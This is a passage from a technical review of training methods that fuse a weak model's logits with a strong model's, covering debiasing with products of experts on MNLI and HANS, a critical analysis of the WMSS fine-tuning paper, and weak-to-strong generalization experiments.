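Both models can still learn the same pattern under this term, so the method also encourages their features to be independent given the label. On every batch, the trainer refits a small classifier at the end of each model to predict the label as well as possible from that model's features alone. If both sets of features contain the same cue, both classifiers use it in full and the product counts it twice. This raises the loss, so training tends to remove the cue from one of the models.

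On HANS, the method raised accuracy from 61.0% to 64.4%, and on hard MNLI examples from 75.6% to 77.6%. Most of the gain came from joint training on the two losses, since the scores without the refitted classifiers were already 64.3% and 77.2%. Using the same architecture for both models consistently gave poor results, and the model meant to be simpler often became at least as accurate as the other. Therefore, even with joint training, which model learns what still depends on a difference in capacity.

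The next table compares ordinary fine-tuning with each method, using BERT-base as the strong model. The HANS figures for TinyBERT are averages of its scores on entailed and non-entailed pairs. The mixed-capacity figures for MNLI come from a test set whose types of text differ from those in the training data.

| Method | Weak model during fused training | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting, without fusion | frozen | 84.2% → 83.5% | 62.4% → 69.2% |
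| Bias product | frozen | 84.2% → 83.0% | 62.4% → 67.9% |
| Learned-Mixin | frozen | 84.2% → 84.3% | 62.4% → 64.0% |
| Learned-Mixin +H | frozen | 84.2% → 84.0% | 62.4% → 66.2% |
| End-to-end product | learns from its own loss | 84.5% → 84.2% | 61.9% → 66.3% |
| Product with TinyBERT | frozen | 84.5% → 81.4% | 62.4% → 68.8% |
| The same plus the strong model's own loss | frozen | 84.5% → 83.3% | 62.4% → 67.9% |
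| Mixed-capacity ensemble | learns from both losses | 84.3% → 83.3% | 61.0% → 64.4% |

Every method helps on HANS, and most lose a little on MNLI. But reweighting does as well as any of the products, so these results don't suggest that the weak model's scores for individual wrong answers matter. The synthetic dataset in which a marker rules out one label is better evidence that they do, because reweighting does poorly there.

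### When the weak model is right for good reasons

The main weakness of these methods is that a shortcut is often real evidence too. "The shop is not open" contradicts "The shop is open" because of the word "not". A weak model that predicts "contradiction" whenever "not" appears gets this pair right, so the fused loss is low and the strong model receives little gradient from an example that could have helped it learn how negation works. Clark and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that this effectively shrinks the training set. They wrote that an ideal method would block the shortcut and still make the strong model solve the example by other means.

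In their detailed HANS results for pairs with reordered words, the bias product raised BERT's accuracy on non-entailed pairs from 49.0% to 81.3%, but lowered it on entailed pairs from 96.3% to 53.7%. The average of the two fell from 72.7% to 67.5%. The overall improvement on HANS came from the other two kinds of pair, where ordinary BERT had labelled almost every pair as entailment. Some of that improvement could come from answering "not entailed" more often, rather than from processing sentence structure better.

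Clark and colleagues measured some of the lost knowledge in visual question answering. A weak model can predict from the words "How many" that the answer should be a number, which is true whatever the picture shows. They therefore brought the weak model back at test time to eliminate answers to which it gave almost no probability, with a threshold that would remove the correct answer less than 0.1% of the time on ordinary data. The strong model then chose among the rest. On a test set with unfamiliar answer patterns, this raised accuracy from 66.1% to 68.4%. In the version without refitted classifiers, accuracy rose from 37.3% to 59.1%, so the strong model alone had been choosing many answers that the weak model could have ruled out.

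The losses also occur on other datasets. After training on SNLI with TinyBERT as the weak model, Sanh and colleagues' BERT improved from 69.7% to 74.1% on a set of science questions but fell from 55.3% to 49.3% on a diagnostic test of inference. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues found improvements on ten of twelve datasets, but they used examples from each dataset to tune the weak model's weight for it. The right amount of debiasing depends on how far the shortcut holds in the new data, which a trainer may not know in advance.

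### The shortcut inside a debiased model

A model that no longer answers according to a shortcut may still detect it. Mendelson and Belinkov tested this with probes, small classifiers that try to predict a property of the input from a trained model's internal representation. One linear probe predicted whether every word of the hypothesis appeared in the premise. Their measure of how easily the probe could extract this property was compression, the number of bits needed to transmit the property without the representation divided by the number needed with it. A higher value means the property is easier to extract.

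For BERT models and MNLI data, the compression achieved by a probe for overlap, which is higher when the information is easier to extract, was 1.4 with random parameters, 1.9 after pretraining and 3.2 after ordinary fine-tuning. Fine-tuning in a product of experts with a frozen TinyBERT raised it to 3.6, and training TinyBERT at the same time raised it to 4.2. With a stronger form of reweighting, it reached 4.9. Models that did better on non-entailed HANS pairs tended to hold more extractable information about overlap.

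The result is less consistent elsewhere. Two debiasing methods reduced compression on SNLI, and the products barely changed it for negation words in a fact-checking dataset. The correlation between robustness and extractability was positive in six of seven combinations of dataset and shortcut, ranging from 0.29 to 0.76, and was −0.26 in the seventh. Each correlation covers only six to eight models. Tests for other linguistic properties, such as tense, found little change, so debiasing did not make all information easier to extract.

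One explanation is that the strong model cancels the weak model's contribution. In the synthetic experiment, the strong model had to read the front marker to lower the probability of the label the marker indicated. But reweighting, which has no weak logits to cancel, raised compression the most on MNLI. Reweighting gives the largest weights to examples on which the shortcut fails, so the cue may become useful as a sign that the label it suggests is wrong.

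Mendelson and Belinkov conclude that unbiased predictions don't reliably indicate an unbiased representation. They add that extractable information isn't necessarily harmful, since detecting negation can help a model understand a sentence. But the strong model can still recognise the shortcut after the weak model is discarded. Later fine-tuning on data with the same shortcut could therefore quickly restore the old behaviour, although their experiments do not test this.

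### Length bias in a reward model

All of these experiments used classifiers with a fixed set of answers or models that answer questions about a passage or picture. The formula also applies to reward models, which score a chatbot's answers and learn from pairs in which people have marked the better one. If r_A and r_B are the scores of two answers, the usual model gives A a probability of σ(r_A − r_B) of being the preferred one, where σ is the two-answer form of softmax. If people tend to prefer longer answers, the reward model can learn to reward length itself. To prevent this, a trainer could fit a weak model with scores l_A and l_B based only on length, freeze it, and train the reward model on

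σ(r_A − r_B + l_A − l_B).

Independence matters here as much as it does for sentence pairs. Suppose people prefer the longer answer 70% of the time, but only because longer answers are usually more thorough. When two answers are equally thorough, people have no preference, but the weak model still gives the longer one 70%. The reward model then has to give the shorter one 70% to bring the fused prediction back to even. It was supposed to ignore length but would now penalise it, and a chatbot trained on its scores could learn to answer too briefly. A weight learned for each pair, as in Learned-Mixin, could in principle avoid this, but it could also shrink to zero.

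A plain product has a further problem in text generation, because even a small model predicts many tokens correctly for good reasons. After "the United States of", the small model gives "America" nearly all the probability, so the strong model receives almost no gradient. Averaging the logits with λ = 0.5 reduces this problem.

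## The weak model as a source of hard negatives

Chen and colleagues use an earlier checkpoint as the weak model because it preserves the model's earlier uncertainty, whereas the debiasing papers used a weak model because it was confidently wrong. The checkpoint assigns more probability to hard negatives than the fine-tuned model does, so mixing in its logits should restore some of the gradient that fades during SFT.

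The method is called WMSS, for "Weak Agents Can Make Strong Agents Stronger". The paper was published in February 2026, and a later revision added benchmarks and two stronger baselines. The accuracy gains are sizeable, but several of the paper's experiments fit the hard-negative explanation poorly.

### The training procedure

Training starts with one epoch of SFT, meaning one pass through the data. The resulting model becomes the strong model, and the base model becomes the weak one.

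The trainer then measures the entropy of both models' predictions on every training example and uses it to select examples. Each example's weight is the sum of the base model's entropy (multiplied by 0.1), the amount by which SFT lowered the entropy (multiplied by 0.8) and the amount by which SFT raised it (multiplied by 0.1). The selection therefore favours examples on which the strong model has become surer than the weak one, which is also where hard negatives should be most common.

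For the second epoch, the trainer runs both models on the selected examples, averages their logits with λ = 0.5, and computes the cross-entropy of the fused prediction against the given answer. The strong model kept after training has the same architecture as before, so running it takes no more compute.

The main training set contains 111,657 mathematics problems with worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. Chen and colleagues kept only solutions whose final answer an automatic checker could verify. They also trained on 19,457 programming examples and 14,882 logic examples. The base models, all small by current standards, were Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B, Qwen2.5-3B and, in the revision, Gemma-3-4B. The number before the B is the parameter count in billions.

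### Accuracy and training time

On seven mathematics benchmarks, the revised paper reports that WMSS raised the average from 64.2% to 69.1% for Qwen3-4B and from 66.9% to 72.8% for Qwen3-8B. SFT also trained for two epochs, so the improvement does not come from extra passes through the data. The first version's averages differ from these by at most 0.2 points, and its scores on the individual benchmarks show where the gains came from:

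| Benchmark | 4B, SFT | 4B, WMSS | 8B, SFT | 8B, WMSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME2025 | 12.2% | 20.0% | 15.6% | 20.0% |
| MATH500 | 66.1% | 71.3% | 72.1% | 75.4% |
| AMC23 | 47.7% | 50.0% | 45.0% | 52.5% |
| AQuA | 61.8% | 67.6% | 63.0% | 77.3% |
| GSM8K | 83.9% | 88.5% | 87.5% | 92.5% |
| MAWPS | 91.3% | 96.2% | 95.1% | 97.8% |
| SVAMP | 85.5% | 90.3% | 88.6% | 94.0% |

WMSS improved every score in the table. For the smaller Qwen2.5-3B the gain was also smaller, from 53.5% to 56.2% on average.

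The averages give every benchmark equal weight, although AIME2025 has only 30 problems. The rise from 12.2% to 20.0% amounts to between two and three more problems solved, yet it supplies over a fifth of the 4B model's average gain. For the 8B model, a third of the gain comes from AQuA, a multiple-choice test. NEFTune, a baseline that adds random noise to the model's input representations, also raised the 8B model's AQuA score, from 63.0% to 71.3%. Random noise contains no information about wrong answers, so much of the improvement on AQuA may not depend on hard negatives either. (With the 4B model, though, NEFTune lowered the AQuA score by about three points.)

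The revised paper compares training times for Qwen3-4B, measured after a shared period of SFT:

| Method | What it does | Time | Gain over SFT in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | trains on the given solutions | 4 h 30 min | – |
| NEFTune | adds noise to the input representations | 4 h 30 min | 0.7 |
| UNDIAL | lowers the correct token's logit | 4 h 31 min | −2.9 |
| SSB | the model, given a hint, teaches itself to answer without one | about 18 h | 1.9 |
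| SPIN | the model learns to prefer the given solutions to its own | about 7 h 53 min | 2.4 |
| WMSS | selects examples and fuses logits | 4 h 49 min | 4.9 |

WMSS took only 19 minutes longer than SFT, even though it runs two models on every example. The difference was small because the timed version removed repeated examples from the selected set. SSB and SPIN are slow because they generate new text during training. To save time, Chen and colleagues trained both on 20,000 of the 111,657 mathematics problems, so these two baselines learned from fewer problems than SFT did.

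### Separating fusion from selection

Selection alone raised the average over AIME2025, MATH500 and GSM8K by 1.9 points, fusion alone by 3.8, and the combination by 5.5. With only three benchmarks, AIME2025 has a large influence here too. Without it, the first version's scores average 75.0% for SFT, 77.8% with selection, 78.9% with fusion and 79.9% with both, and fusion's lead over selection shrinks to about a point.

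If hard negatives explain the gain, fusion should help more on the selected examples, since these tend to be cases where the weak model is less sure than the strong one. But fusion added 3.8 points without selection and 3.6 points with it. Fusion and selection seem to work independently, although variation between runs could hide a moderate interaction.

That variation appears large. MATH500 scores for the default configuration of WMSS on Qwen3-4B range from 68.2% in the table that tests the selection weights to 71.3% in the first version's main results and 73.3% in the table that varies λ. This difference of about five points is as large as the method's gain over SFT on this benchmark. The choice of test problems can't explain it, because all the tables use the same 500 problems. The models' training or the test conditions must have differed.

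Chen and colleagues chose the selection weights partly based on AIME2025 scores. When they removed the weight on examples whose entropy had risen, the AIME2025 score fell from 16.7% to 10.3%, but the MATH500 score rose from 68.2% to 70.2%. They take this as evidence that such examples help with harder problems. The fall on AIME2025 is about two problems out of 30. Using benchmark scores to choose the weights may also favour WMSS slightly in the main results.

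### Varying the mixing weight

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with 17 values of λ between 0.1 and 0.9. The table gives a selection of the results.

| λ | MATH500 | AQuA | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 71.4% | 77.2% | 71.7% |
| 0.3 | 70.8% | 74.7% | 72.7% |
| 0.42 | 74.9% | 73.9% | 75.5% |
| 0.5 | 73.3% | 73.9% | 74.4% |
| 0.58 | 73.3% | 70.2% | 73.6% |
| 0.6 | 68.9% | 64.8% | 69.7% |
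| 0.7 | 71.7% | 66.9% | 72.7% |
| 0.9 | 66.1% | 60.8% | 67.6% |

The averages leave out AMC23, where all the methods score fairly low, so they are higher than averages over all seven benchmarks would be. Chen and colleagues claim that even λ = 0.9, at 67.6%, beats every baseline, but this is true only if the baselines' averages still include AMC23. On the same six benchmarks, SFT averages about 67.0% and SSB, the best baseline, about 69.7%. WMSS with λ = 0.9 is barely ahead of SFT and two points behind SSB, while λ = 0.6 is level with SSB.

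Chen and colleagues describe the results as a broad inverted U, and accuracy is highest in the middle of the range, but the average drops by 3.9 points between λ = 0.58 and λ = 0.6, then recovers by 3.0 points at λ = 0.7. Such a small change in the mixing weight should hardly matter, and all six benchmarks fall and then rise together, which suggests that the training run at λ = 0.6 happened to produce a worse model. If one training run can miss the trend by three or four points, the 1.1-point lead of λ = 0.42 over the default of 0.5 is no reason to prefer it.

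The low accuracy at λ = 0.9 is roughly what the gradient formula predicts, because fused training turns into SFT as λ approaches 1. But example selection should still have helped, and the model trained with λ = 0.9 averages 54.7% on AIME2025, MATH500 and GSM8K, close to the 54.4% of SFT and below the 56.3% that selection achieved without fusion.

More surprisingly, the strong model does well at λ = 0.1, where the weak model supplies 90% of the fused logits and therefore most of the error the strong model trains on. The strong model averages 71.7%, 4.7 points above SFT, and its AQuA score of 77.2% is the highest for any λ. For Qwen3-4B, giving the weak model too much weight did less harm than giving it too little. However, Chen and colleagues report underfitting for a weaker base model, which scored only 13% on MATH500 with λ = 0.3.

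This asymmetry is evidence that the weak model makes a real contribution. But we can't tell from it which part of the weak model's output helps, because a lower λ gives more weight to the weak model's logits and also scales down the strong model's. A weak model that gave every token the same logit could produce some of the same benefit.

### The crossover at 0.49

Chen and colleagues connect the best range of λ, about 0.42 to 0.48, with a formula for the two models' shares of each update. Under plain gradient descent, a model's contribution to reducing the fused loss depends on the square of its mixing weight and on how strongly its logits respond to a change in its parameters. If the strong model's response is a times as large as the weak model's, a single step reduces the loss at a rate proportional to

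S(λ) = (1−λ)² + aλ².

The first term is the weak model's contribution and the second is the strong model's. They are equal at

λ = 1 / (1 + √a),

which Chen and colleagues call the crossover. Above it, the strong model contributes more.

The value of *a* is an estimate rather than a direct measurement. It is the squared ratio of the strong model's centred logit length to the weak model's, which assumes that a model with more spread-out logits also responds more strongly. Before fused training, these lengths were 1,240 and 1,191, which gives *a* ≈ 1.08 and a crossover at 0.49, the value in the revision.

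The first version put the crossover at 0.455, inside the best range, by comparing the strong model's length before fused training with the weak model's length after it (1,035). Using both lengths after training would give 0.457, so mixing the two times affects the estimate less than the choice of when to measure. Because the estimate moves from 0.455 to 0.49 depending on when the lengths are measured, it can't identify a narrow range of λ.

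Even with a perfect estimate, equal contributions are no reason to expect high accuracy. With a = 1.08, S(λ) is lowest at λ = 0.48, where it equals 0.52. It rises to 0.82 at λ = 0.1 and 0.89 at λ = 0.9. For a given error in the fused prediction, each step therefore reduces the loss most slowly very close to the λ where the formula is supposed to explain the best results. Slower progress could leave more error to learn from, but Chen and colleagues don't argue this, and the formula does not contain the quantities needed to test it.

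They call the agreement a heuristic check and caution that the crossover concerns shares of a single update, not accuracy. The formula also leaves out the effect of AdamW.

### Does the weak model stay fixed?

The hard-negative explanation suggests keeping the weak model frozen, so that it stays uncertain while the strong model improves. Suppose the strong logits are (4, 1, 0), the weak logits are (3, 1, 0), the first token is correct, and λ = 0.5. Raising only the strong model's correct logit to 7 leaves a gradient of 0.0089 on its second logit. If the weak model's correct logit also rises by 3, the gradient is only 0.0020, less than the 0.0025 from SFT.

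The experiments don't support the idea that the old checkpoint is valuable because it preserves old mistakes. On MATH500, training with a frozen weak model scored 63.2%, 5.6 points lower than joint training. It also scored lower than the 66.1% that the first version of the paper reports for SFT, although on GSM8K it beat SFT by about two points. The gap between frozen and joint training on MATH500 is about as large as the variation in the default configuration's score from table to table, so the comparison needs to be repeated.

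It is also unclear which of these versions produced the main results. The published algorithm updates both models. In the revision's appendix, Chen and colleagues call the models a "jointly optimized" pair, but a few paragraphs later they write that "the weak agent itself is not updated".

The first version reports measurements of the weak model on 200 training examples before and after fused training. The model's entropy rose from 0.52 to 2.43, and its average probability for the top token fell from 0.83 to 0.53. A frozen model would have given the same figures both times, so the weak model must have been training, at least in the run behind these measurements.

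Given these figures, part of the hard-negative explanation could still hold. By the rough calculation from the models' average confidence, fusion would at first cut the gradient on the strong model's wrong tokens to 53% of its SFT value. After fused training, with average top-token probabilities of 0.83 and 0.53, the gradient would be 88% of its SFT value. AdamW would compensate for a uniform reduction in either case, but the weak model is now much less certain and changes the fused prediction far more. Joint training could therefore have worked better because it made the weak model weaker.

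The weak model would then no longer reflect past confusion, because training would have replaced its original predictions with new uncertainty. A model that spreads its probability widely is also closer to uniform, and a uniform model contributes little except a change of scale.

It is not clear why the weak model became so unsure. The fused loss pushes both models' logits towards the correct token, so it should have made the weak model more confident on the training data. But the loss also allows opposite changes in the two models, known as learner collusion, and the weak model may have drifted in this way. The first version does not report the weak model's accuracy after training, which could show how much it had deteriorated.

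### A nearly identical partner

Chen and colleagues also tried a weak model that was almost the same as the strong one, and accuracy fell to 48.4%, far below ordinary fine-tuning. They regard the difference between the models as the source of the training signal, which would explain why such a weak model gave little benefit, but not why it did harm.

If two models have nearly the same margins, so does their average, and the fused prediction is almost identical to the strong model's own. Fusion at λ = 0.5 halves the strong model's gradient, but AdamW largely undoes this, so training should resemble another epoch of SFT. It continues to do so if both models train and respond similarly to the updates, because their margins stay close. If the partner is frozen, a gap opens gradually as the strong model learns, which should at worst sharpen the strong model's predictions.

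Example selection might explain part of the collapse. It relies mainly on the difference in entropy between the two models, which for nearly identical models is largely small, accidental variation, so the selected examples could be a poor sample of the training data. Alternatively, the two models could have drifted apart during joint training in a way that left the strong one unable to work alone. Repeating the run without selection, and scoring each model separately as well as the two combined, would help to distinguish these explanations. The collapse suggests that factors other than hard negatives can have a large effect on the outcome.

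### The fall in wrong-token logits

Chen and colleagues conclude that WMSS works mainly by suppressing wrong tokens. Their main evidence from inside the models is a comparison of logits after three epochs. The mean logit of all tokens except the correct one was 2.09 after SFT and 0.90 after WMSS, a reduction of 56.9%. The correct token's logit was almost the same, at 35.88 after SFT and 36.10 after WMSS.

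Softmax ignores any constant added to all the logits, so we can't tell from the data whether WMSS suppresses the wrong tokens or raises the correct one. Adding 1.19 to every WMSS logit would bring the mean of the wrong tokens back to 2.09 and put the correct token at 37.29, without changing any probabilities. WMSS would then appear to work entirely by raising the correct token. The percentage reduction is equally arbitrary. If both models' logits were 10 higher, the same difference of 1.19 would be a reduction of only 10%.

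The gap between the correct token's logit and the average wrong token's logit does not depend on such a constant, and it grew from 33.79 to 35.20. But this average covers about 152,000 tokens, nearly all of them implausible. If training lowered the logits of ten plausible wrong tokens by 5 each, each would become about 150 times less likely relative to the correct token, yet the average would fall by only 0.0003. The actual fall of 1.19 must therefore come mostly from implausible tokens, which received almost no direct gradient.

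Chen and colleagues themselves offer another cause for changes in the mean. Adding the same amount to every logit does not change the loss, so nothing restores the mean if random variation or the optimiser's settings move it. They use this to explain why the raw logits drift late in training. The same drift, rather than hard negatives, could account for much of the fall in the wrong-token mean.

A more informative measurement would take the few wrong tokens that the weak model scores highest at each position and compare their margins after SFT and after WMSS. The comparison should use problems outside the training set, since the purpose of suppressing hard negatives is to avoid similar mistakes on new problems.

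### Wrong tokens that are not mistakes

A hard negative can be a valid continuation. A worked solution might continue with "So x = 4" where the model would have written "Therefore x = 4", which is also correct. The loss still treats "Therefore" as a wrong token, and it counts as a hard negative if the base model assigns it a higher probability than the fine-tuned model does.

Such cases may be common because the training solutions come from DeepSeek-R1, which has a recognisable way of reasoning at length, checking itself and marking its final answer. Only the fine-tuned model has learned these habits, so some of the largest gaps between it and the base model may involve wording and format, and only a minority may involve mathematical errors.

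Learning the format better could still raise benchmark scores, because an automatic grader can only mark a final answer it can find. In these experiments, Gemma-3-4B often failed to put the required markers around its reasoning and answers, and Chen and colleagues had to remove the markers from its training data. WMSS might therefore help partly by making models finish their solutions in the expected format. Comparing the proportion of answers the grader could read before and after fused training would show how much of the gain comes from this.

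### The missing controls

Chen and colleagues use UNDIAL and NEFTune to argue that WMSS benefits from the content of the weak model's predictions. UNDIAL, which changes the logits without using an earlier checkpoint, reduced accuracy. NEFTune, which adds noise, helped less than WMSS. But neither method resembles fused training closely enough to isolate the weak model's contribution. UNDIAL comes from research on making models forget and works against the correct answer. NEFTune alters the input and doesn't change the scale of the logits in the loss.

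A better control would keep the WMSS procedure and replace only the weak model's logits:

| Replacement for the weak logits | What remains of the original procedure | What disappears |
|---|---|---|
| zeros for all tokens | the strong model's reduced share in the fused logits | everything the weak model knows |
| weak logits shuffled among the plausible wrong tokens | the weak model's logit for the correct token and its range of values for wrong ones | which wrong tokens it prefers |
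| a rescaled copy of the strong logits that gives the correct token the same fused probability | the total probability of wrong tokens | the weak model's own ranking of the wrong tokens |

Random logits drawn for the whole vocabulary would be a poorer test, because they would give high values mostly to tokens that already have almost no probability under the strong model. The fused prediction would then differ from the original in more than one way. Shuffling the weak logits among, say, the ten wrong tokens with the highest strong-model logits would avoid this.

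If the identity of the hard negatives matters, the real weak model should do clearly better than all three replacements. If zeros do just as well, the benefit comes from scale. If the rescaled copy does as well as the real model but zeros do worse, the weak model may help by showing which positions need more training, without identifying particular wrong tokens. Linear mixing would be another comparison, because it uses only the weak model's probability for the correct token.

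These runs would be practical because the code is public and fused training of the 4B model takes less than five hours on eight H800 processors. Chen and colleagues have already trained 17 models to vary the mixing weight λ. Three or four controls, each repeated with several random seeds, would help more to explain why the method works than a finer search for the best λ.

### Related methods from 2025

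In *LLMBoost*, Chen, Ai and colleagues (2025) had also trained one language model to correct another's errors. They adapted boosting, in which each new model focuses on the errors of earlier ones. A later model uses the internal representations of an earlier model and is trained to reduce that model's mistakes. LLMBoost keeps all the models in use after training, so a later model can rely on an earlier one without any loss. WMSS has to get the whole benefit into the strong model's parameters, so good results from a chain of models are only weak evidence that WMSS works.

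*LightReasoner*, by Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), keeps only the strong model, as WMSS does, but uses the weak model to construct the training target. It compares the two models' predictions at each step of a solution and selects the steps where they differ most. For the tokens that are plausible under the strong model, it divides the strong model's probabilities by the weak model's and rescales the ratios to sum to 1. It then trains the strong model to match this target. Suppose the strong model gives two plausible tokens 60% and 30%, and the weak model gives them 30% and 60%. The ratios are 2 and 0.5, so the target is 80% and 20%, and training moves the strong model's probability for the first token from 60% towards 80%.

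This target depends on which tokens the weak model prefers. If the weak model were uniform, the ratios would reproduce the strong model's probabilities for the plausible tokens, and there would be almost nothing to learn. Wang and colleagues report higher accuracy on mathematics benchmarks, using no correct answers and a small fraction of the tokens that SFT needs. This is some evidence that a weak model's preferences can help a stronger one, but part of the benefit may come from choosing the right steps. The method also has no fused loss, so the result doesn't establish how WMSS works.

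### Tasks with more than one good answer

Chen and colleagues tested WMSS only on mathematics, programming and logic, where a final answer is usually either right or wrong. They warn that the method could make a model overconfident when several answers are acceptable, as in conversation or open-ended writing, or when the model should express doubt. A training example shows only one acceptable continuation, and fused training may treat the others as hard negatives and lower their probability. For example, a model asked to name a bakery should still be able to suggest several names.

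Chen and colleagues expect the strong model to be less certain than the weak one on only a few tokens, but they don't report how many. The number could vary by task. For example, SFT on mathematics might make a model less certain about ordinary prose. The base model would then be more certain than the strong model on text where the strong model had something to relearn.

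## When the weak model supplies the labels

Weak-Driven Learning trains on given answers and uses the weak model only to alter the prediction. Sometimes there are no reliable answers. For example, people who supervise a system more capable than themselves may be unable to tell whether a million lines of its code are safe to run. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) studied a stand-in for this problem, in which a weak model replaces the human supervisor and a strong model trains on its labels. The strong model usually became more accurate than its supervisor, an effect they call weak-to-strong generalization.

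### Performance gap recovered

Burns and colleagues fine-tuned a small pretrained model on half of a dataset with correct labels, then used it to label the other half. They fine-tuned a larger model on these weak labels. To find the larger model's ceiling, they also fine-tuned it on correct labels. Their measure, the performance gap recovered (PGR), is the share of the distance between the weak model and the ceiling that the strong model covers. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives the formula as

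PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak).

If the weak model scores 60%, the ceiling is 90%, and the strong model scores 75% after training on weak labels, then PGR is 50%. At a PGR of zero, the strong model is no better than the weak model.

The models came from the GPT-4 family and spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute. On 22 language classification tasks, PGR was above 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often above 50% for the largest students. On chess puzzles, it was close to zero with the smallest supervisors but could exceed 40% when the supervisor and student were closer in size. For reward models trained on ChatGPT preference data, it was usually about 10%.

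### Mixing targets instead of predictions

In the language tasks, the weak labels are soft, meaning that the target is the weak model's whole probability distribution. The cross-entropy against a target distribution q is −Σ q_k log p_s(k), and its gradient on the strong logits is p_s − q. With weak labels, this is

p_s − p_w.

Using the weak model's probabilities as the target pulls up the wrong tokens to which it gives high probability, whereas fusing its logits into the prediction pushes those tokens down harder. In the earlier example, the strong logits are (4, 1, 0), the weak logits are (1, 1.5, 0) and the first token is correct. Fusing at λ = 0.5 with the true label gives a gradient of (−0.135, 0.105, 0.030), so the update raises the correct token's logit. Using the weak probabilities as the label gives (0.605, −0.500, −0.105), so the update lowers the correct token's logit and raises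 both wrong ones.

To let the strong model disagree with its supervisor, Burns and colleagues added an auxiliary confidence loss. Write CE(p, q) for the cross-entropy of a prediction p against a target q, and let ŷ_s be the strong model's own hard prediction, which puts all the probability on one answer. With a confidence weight c, the loss is

(1−c)·CE(p_s, p_w) + c·CE(p_s, ŷ_s).

Cross-entropy is linear in its target, so this average of two losses equals a single loss against the averaged target. The gradient is

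p_s − [(1−c)·p_w + c·ŷ_s].

The method therefore mixes targets linearly and leaves the prediction alone. Averaging two models' losses does not mix their predictions in this way.

Suppose the strong model assigns 70% probability to one of two answers and the weak model assigns it 40%. With the weak labels alone, the gradient on that answer's logit is 0.3, so training lowers the logit. With c = 0.75, the target becomes 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.75, or 0.85, so training raises the logit.

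A consequence follows from this formula for any task with two answers. The target gives the strong model's hard prediction a probability of at least c, so once c reaches 0.5, the weak label can no longer outvote it. Burns and colleagues raised c from zero to its maximum over the first 20% of training. The maximum was 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. The weak labels could therefore reverse the preferred answer in a target only during roughly the first 13% to 20% of training. After that they affected how confident the target was. (The hard prediction can still change later, because updates from other examples alter the strong model. Burns and colleagues also moved the threshold between the two answers so that half of each batch fell on either side.)

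The confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. For smaller students, it did slightly worse than training on the weak labels alone, presumably because those students' own predictions are less reliable.

In preliminary experiments, Burns and colleagues also tried log-linear targets. A target proportional to the product of the two models' probabilities improved on plain weak labels in two language tasks but did worse than the confidence loss. A geometric mean gave no improvement. The targets' margins may explain these results. With two possible answers, the geometric mean lies between p_s and p_w, so it pulls the strong model in the same direction as the weak label, but less far. The product has a margin of m_s + m_w, which always moves the strong model towards the answer the weak model prefers.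 When the models disagree, the confidence loss can reinforce the strong model's answer, but neither of these targets can.

### Fusing the labeller's logits

A trainer could use weak labels and also add the weak model's logits to the prediction. The following is a derivation, not an experimental result, and it assumes the weak model is frozen.

With soft weak labels, the target is the weak model's own prediction, so this is the earlier case where the weak model already matches the data. Under weighted log-linear mixing, the optimum is p_s = p_w, where the strong model matches the weak model as it would without fusion. In a product of experts, the optimum is for the strong model to give every answer the same probability.

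For example, suppose the strong model assigns 90% probability to the correct one of two answers and the weak model assigns it 70%. The gradient on the correct answer's logit is 0.20 without fusion, 0.06 with an equal log-linear mix and 0.25 with a product of experts. In all three cases, training lowers the strong model's probability for the correct answer, towards 70% in the first two and towards 50% in the third.

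Hard weak labels keep only the weak model's top answer. Wherever the weak model is confident, the fused prediction is close to the label, so the strong model receives little gradient. Burns and colleagues found that their weak labels were typically well calibrated, which means that labels given with 95% confidence are wrong about 5% of the time. The next table shows the size of the gradient on the labelled answer's logit, assuming perfect calibration and a strong model that gives two answers equal probability.

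| Weak model's confidence | Chance that the label is wrong | No fusion | Log-linear mix, λ = 0.5 | Product of experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| 55% | 45% | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.45 |

Fusion concentrates training on the labels most likely to be wrong. If the two kinds of example are equally common, wrong labels supply 25% of the total gradient without fusion, 34% with the log-linear mix and 41% with the product. Fusion also makes the total gradient smaller, which Adam can compensate for, but Adam can't correct the larger share from wrong labels.

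It is unclear how much this would hurt in practice. Burns and colleagues tried the opposite, training only on the 5% to 20% of examples in each class with the most confident weak labels. This helped when the weak labels were about 60% accurate, but not when they were 70% to 80% accurate.

Fused training gets its useful signal from the difference between the labels and the weak model's predictions, so its benefits depend on labels that carry information the weak model lacks. Debiasing and Weak-Driven Learning both use labels that are right on some examples that the weak model gets wrong. If the weak model produces the labels, that difference disappears or, with hard labels, reflects only the weak model's uncertainty.

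### Early stopping and prior knowledge

The optimum alone doesn't predict the result of training, because it would also rule out the gains that Burns and colleagues observed without fusion. They point out that with unlimited data, fitting the weak labels should make the strong model imitate the weak one perfectly, giving a PGR of zero. The strong model does better because training ends before it reaches this optimum and because it starts with knowledge from pretraining.

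Their training curves support this explanation. When the gap between the models was large, the strong model's accuracy often rose and then fell, well before the first pass through the data ended. Stopping at the best point according to the correct labels, which a real trainer would not have, raised PGR by about 5 percentage points for reward models and 15 for language tasks. Choosing the stopping point by agreement with the weak labels instead recovered only part of this gain on the language tasks.

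Several theoretical papers examine what lets the student do better than copy its teacher. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) analyses linear regression and treats a shorter training run as regularisation that filters out the teacher's noise. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, study two-layer networks with random, fixed features, where the stronger network is the wider one. In the best case, the student's error scales as the square of the teacher's, so cutting the teacher's error to a tenth would cut the student's to about a hundredth. With other stopping times or more complicated targets, the improvement can be smaller or vanish.

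Early stopping may not be the only route to weak-to-strong generalization. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) examines the role of the number of weakly labelled examples when a student has the same capacity and training rule as its teacher and is trained to convergence without regularisation. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) attributes the strong model's advantage to its prior knowledge. In that analysis, the strong model learns the target task from the weak one while keeping its knowledge of other tasks, which the specialised weak model never had.

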